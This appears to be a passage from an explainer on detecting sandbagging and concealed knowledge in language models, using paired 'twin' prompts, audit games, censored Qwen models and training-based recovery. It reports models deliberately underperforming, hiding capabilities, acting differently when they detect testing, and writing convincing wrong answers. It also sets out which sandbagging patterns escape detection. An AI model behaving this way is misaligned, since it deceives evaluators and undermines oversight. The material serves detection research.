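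A tester can write several twins for each question, from very close to fairly loose, to see how much the result depends on how closely the twins match the question. If the close twins imply a hidden accuracy of 50% and the looser ones imply 70% for the same questions, the extra 20 points probably arise because the looser twins are easier. The tester should decide in advance which twin counts, such as the closest one the model answers, and report how many questions needed a looser one. A tester who chose after seeing the answers could easily favour twins that the model got right.

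Testers can also include decoys, which are twins that should fail. One kind asks about something invented. If the answer key says that the imaginary town of Brindlemoor dates from 1742, a model that gives that year must have found it in the prompt. Another kind reuses the existing twins. The tester pairs each original with the twin of a different question on the same subject, then recalculates the two calibration rates. In the worked example with 1,000 questions, the rates before the swap were 83.3% and 16.7%, a gap of about 67 points, which should nearly disappear afterward. If the gap is still 50 points, the twins mostly measure how well the model knows the subject, not whether it knows the particular fact.

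Judging twins need plausible wrong answers as decoys. As Davidson and colleagues note, "Banana" is much easier to reject as the capital of France than "London". Outdated answers make especially good decoys. When the researchers replaced an invented fact with a new version, the models began to state the new answer but still accepted the old one as correct. For example, Almaty was the capital of Kazakhstan until 1997, and a model that accepts both Almaty and Astana as the current capital should get no credit for Astana.

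## What the comparison shows if a model answers badly on purpose

Even a well-matched twin is informative only if the model tries to answer it correctly. This is the last of the four assumptions behind the estimate of hidden accuracy, and it does not hold for a sandbagging model. The tester can see when a model refuses to answer, but will mistake a deliberate wrong answer for ignorance because it looks like any other mistake.

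In the worked example with 1,000 questions, the model refused 400 originals and probably knew about two-thirds of the answers. If it had instead deliberately answered those 400 originals and their twins wrongly, its raw accuracy would still be 42%, but the upper bound would drop from 82% to 42% because there would be no refusals. The wrong answers to the twins would seem to confirm that the model lacked the facts. The twins would also look like better matches than before, because the gap between the two calibration rates would grow from 67 points to 79.

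The model could also refuse the originals as before and underperform only on the twins. Suppose its true hidden accuracy is 66.7%:

| Twins the model misses on purpose | Estimated hidden accuracy | Gap between calibration rates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 67 points |
| A third of those it could get right, on all subjects | 69.0% | 29 points |
| A third of those it could get right, only where it refused the original | 50.0% | 67 points |
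| All of those it could get right, only where it refused the original | 16.7% | 67 points |

If a model deliberately answers twins wrong on every subject, the estimate hardly changes, because the calibration rates change too, and the narrower gap between them is a warning sign. If it answers wrong only on the twins of prompts it refused, the error in the estimate is much larger and there is no such warning sign. The second pattern is also more plausible for a model that hides one kind of knowledge, because it has no reason to do badly on anything else.

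### Looking for deliberate errors in the scores

Multiple-choice twins are one possible way to catch a model that avoids right answers. A model that knows none of the answers should get about 100 of 400 four-option questions right by guessing. If it gets only 70, it is probably recognising the right answers and avoiding them. Psychologists use tests like this to detect people who exaggerate their symptoms.

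Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, tested the idea by telling three small models to underperform deliberately. Each model answered 500 questions in each of four subjects. Every question had ten options, so guessing would give 10%. None of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored significantly below 10%, and the lowest score was 15.6%.

When told to underperform, Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini mostly gave the same answers as before. Llama-3-8B got worse, but largely because it chose E or F for 58% of its answers. On physics questions where the right answer was E, its accuracy rose by 33 points. When Cacioli told the models to pick the least likely answer instead, Qwen's accuracy on economics fell to 2.4%. Qwen could clearly identify many of the right answers and avoid them, but the instruction to underperform did not make it do so.

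A score far below chance is good evidence of hidden knowledge, but a score above chance is not evidence that the model tried to answer correctly. A follow-up study, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), looks for unusual patterns in the answer letters a model picks. According to the study, a sophisticated model could imitate both the accuracy and the spread of letters of an honest one.

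A test can also keep the question the same and change the stated consequence of answering correctly. *Propensities Please* (2026) describes a test where a system prompt first gives the model a reason to hide its abilities. The model then gets data-analysis questions either plain or with a note saying that some of its capabilities will be removed if it gives one more correct answer. A lower score with the note suggests sandbagging. But a model that does equally badly with and without the note will look honest, because the tester may not know what it can really do.

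### An audit of five models

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether auditors could identify models that were sandbagging, or concealing their abilities. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, split into two teams. One team prepared five models, and the other, with three or four members, had to work out which were sandbagging and on which tests. The tests covered reasoning, programming, graduate-level science, computer-security puzzles and noughts and crosses.

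Cedar sandbagged on many of the tests, and Oak only on the security puzzles. The first team had trained both to imitate a weaker model except under a condition that the auditors did not know about. The other three models, Baobab, Maple and Yew, were honest, but Baobab and Maple had odd, harmless habits intended to mislead the auditors.

In the first round, the auditors had 160 working hours and could read the models' replies, change the prompts and use linear probes. They classified only one of the five models correctly. They judged only Cedar fit for release, and were over 90% confident that each of the honest models was sandbagging. In the second round, they had another 80 hours and could train the models. They classified two correctly, identifying Cedar as sandbagging and Maple as honest, but lost confidence in their earlier, correct verdict on Oak.

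| Method | Sandbagging models | Honest models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading replies | Nothing suspicious in Cedar, some signs in Oak | Many false alarms |
| Changing the prompt | Little gain for Cedar, 8 points for Oak on the security puzzles | Often gained as much |
| Linear probes | Flagged Cedar, failed on Oak | False alarms for Baobab and Maple |
| Training on one correct example | Large gains for both, though the auditors did not have time to try it on Oak's puzzles | Gains of about 10 points on some tests, and more on noughts and crosses |

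Changing the prompt is the method closest to a paired-prompt comparison, and most of the first-round verdicts depended on it. The auditors expected sandbagging models to improve much more than honest ones when the prompt changed. But honest models often improved just as much, even with prompts unrelated to the task, and different models responded to different prompts. Cedar gained less than Yew. So a better score after a prompt change does not necessarily mean that the model had been holding back, and a lack of improvement does not show that it was trying. The auditors changed the instructions around the questions and did not write calibrated twins, so this was not a full test of paired prompts.

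Yew was a copy of a small Llama model, padded with layers that did nothing so that it looked larger. The auditors expected more from it than it could do and wrongly concluded, with 95% confidence, that it was sandbagging, even though they had the same Llama model as a trusted reference.

Probes did better than prompts. They pointed to deception in Cedar across many tests, but they also reacted to Baobab's habit of using double negatives, and the auditors did not trust them enough to rely on them. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) notes more generally that probes vary from model to model and generalise poorly from one kind of deception to another.

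The auditors' most effective way to detect a model answering badly on purpose was to train it on one correct solution to a problem from a test, then check whether its score on that test jumped. Cedar's gains were largest on the tests where it had been hiding the most ability. Taylor and colleagues later found that the same training would have raised Oak's score on the security puzzles by about 35 points. A gain that large would probably have exposed Oak, but Oak had been hiding only 13 points, so the size of a gain is not a reliable measure of how much a model was concealing.

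The main weakness of using training to detect sandbagging is that honest models can improve too. Baobab, an honest model, gained 10 points on the science test, which kept the auditors suspicious of it. This may be less of a problem with factual questions, because one worked example can't teach a model hundreds of unrelated facts.

Training the two sandbagging models to stop refusing quickly brought their refusals close to zero but did not raise their test scores. This supports Redwood Research's warning that a helpful-only version of a model may still underperform.

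This result is from one team of auditors facing opponents who were trying to fool them, and both sandbagging models came from the same Llama model. The rules also rewarded confident verdicts, so the auditors may have overstated their suspicions. They did better in a practice game with simpler models, where they caught one of the two sandbagging models, moderately suspected the other and made no false accusations.

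Concealment seems to make a large difference to whether sabotage is detected. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of models trained to sabotage Anthropic but not to hide it. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three saboteurs and raised no false alarms about two harmless models.

### Models that misstate facts they know

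Researchers usually study concealment in models they have trained to conceal something, because they then know what is hidden. But such models may not behave like ones that hide things for other reasons. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, instead used models that Chinese developers trained to censor political subjects. When asked about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests or the treatment of Uyghurs, these models may refuse, leave out important facts or state falsehoods. They also sometimes answer correctly, which is good evidence that they have the knowledge.

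The facts in an answer can also be checked, because the researchers wrote 90 questions and listed more than 1,500 true facts that belonged in the answers. One question asks which symbols people in China use to remember the Tiananmen protests, and the facts include candles and the image of "Tank Man". The researchers took the list from an uncensored model's replies and had a second model check it. They favoured questions that a censored model sometimes answered truthfully over ones it always refused, so the results may not hold for subjects on which a model never answers truthfully.

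The main tests used two Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Several changes to the prompt or the model's training brought out more facts, though none eliminated false answers. The clearest result came from training the smaller model on examples of honesty unrelated to the censored subjects. Across ten replies to each question, the share of facts it stated correctly rose from 26% to 73%. The training examples did not contain those facts, so the model must already have known them.

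Casademunt and colleagues also asked the models to judge whether their own replies were true. When a model saw its reply presented as another model's work, it classified the reply almost as accurately as the uncensored GPT-4.1 mini did. It was less reliable when asked directly whether it had just said anything inaccurate or biased. The larger model then falsely admitted to errors more often, and the smaller one admitted to errors more often after true replies than after false ones. These tests left out replies that were hard to label as true or false, so the models would probably do worse on a full set.

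A paired prompt that asks a model to judge an answer may also work for facts the model misstates. Suppose a biscuit company trains a chatbot to say that the company was founded in 1900, although it had earlier learned that the true year is 1920. When a user asks for the year, the chatbot says 1900. The paired prompt could present each date as somebody else's claim and ask whether it is accurate. If the chatbot rejects 1900 and accepts 1920, it probably knows the right answer.

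A chatbot that answers badly on purpose gives a wrong answer instead of refusing, so the tester also has to follow up wrong answers with judging twins, which ask whether a given answer is correct. The chatbot will pass some of these because recognising a fact is easier than recalling it. To allow for this, the tester can compare subjects. Suppose the chatbot gets 50 questions about its own company wrong but passes the judging twins for 40 of them. It also gets 50 questions about other companies wrong and passes the twins for 15. If the two sets are equally hard, about 15 of the 40 passes would be expected anyway, and the other 25 suggest that the chatbot knows the answers but misstates them.

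The comparison works only if whatever makes the model misstate a fact does not also affect how it judges statements written by others. In the Qwen models, censorship mostly left that judgement intact. A model that was trying to hide its knowledge could misjudge those statements too.

### Training away deliberate errors

A tester who can train a model may be able to remove the underperformance before running the comparison. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb* describes a 2026 study of this by Ryd and colleagues. One team trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to give plausible wrong answers when a system prompt told it to, which it did up to 90% of the time. A second team then tried to recover the model's full ability in olympiad mathematics, science and programming. The second team could use only ten verified answers and supervision from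 weaker models, to imitate a future in which models are more capable than the people checking them.

Training the model to copy a weaker model's answers recovered 85% to 94% of its ability with the better of two supervisors, but only 40% in mathematics with the worse one. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded answers that the supervisor approved of, nearly always failed when used alone. The model either learned to write convincing wrong answers or never gave a right one that could be rewarded. Copying followed by reinforcement learning recovered 88% to 99%, even with the worse supervisor. Copying apparently disrupted the habit of answering wrongly, which gave the second stage some right answers to reward.

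The results were much poorer when the model could tell training from real use. With the worse supervisor, recovery fell from 88% to 36% in mathematics and from 99% to 60% in science. Such a model can answer correctly during training, leaving nothing to correct, and go back to wrong answers afterwards.

If the twins look more like test questions than the originals do, a model may behave differently on the two for reasons unrelated to the facts. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that models underperform more when a prompt gives them a stronger impression that they are being tested, though the effect was smaller on programming tasks. Testers can reduce the risk by writing both prompts the way ordinary users would.

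The study used short tasks and a model narrowly trained to underperform, so this behavior may have been easier to remove than underperformance that developed unintentionally.

### Evidence from ordinary models

There is much less evidence of deliberate underperformance in models that nobody trained to conceal anything. Van der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *AI Sandbagging*, conclude that capability tests are vulnerable to it, but the leading models in their study did worse on selected tests because the researchers told them to. Cacioli also cites a 2024 study by Meinke and colleagues in which some models underperformed strategically without being told to. The researchers had designed the scenarios to give the models an incentive to underperform, so the study shows that ordinary models can do this but not how often they do.

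The censored Qwen models are better evidence of false answers in everyday use. But their developers trained them to avoid certain subjects, and they give false answers to anyone who asks, not just to testers. A hidden safeguard can also mislead a tester. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reports that Claude Fable 5 quietly passed some requests about building AI to a weaker model. A paired-prompt comparison could have counted the weaker model's mistakes as Fable 5's.

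Developers now treat sandbagging as a possibility they have to argue against. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. But it lists as limitations that the company may be underestimating both those capabilities and how often models recognise tests. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, writes that Anthropic's models recognised tests in some scenarios and changed their behaviour, but this does not show that they hid knowledge.

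According to Kumari, the report gives two broad reasons why a model might sandbag. It might be reluctant to behave dishonestly, even in a test of how well it can deceive, or it might want to improve its chances of release or reduce the monitoring it faces. The first reason resembles an ordinary safety refusal, except that the tester sees a poor attempt instead. Anthropic is trying to make its tests more realistic, partly by basing them on records of real use within the company. It also plans to keep relying on evidence gathered outside of testing, such as monitoring of models in use.

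Another safeguard is to read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Anthropic considers it unlikely that a model would answer badly on purpose without mentioning it there. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi doubts that this will remain true and expects the assumption to fail just when models become dangerous enough for it to matter.
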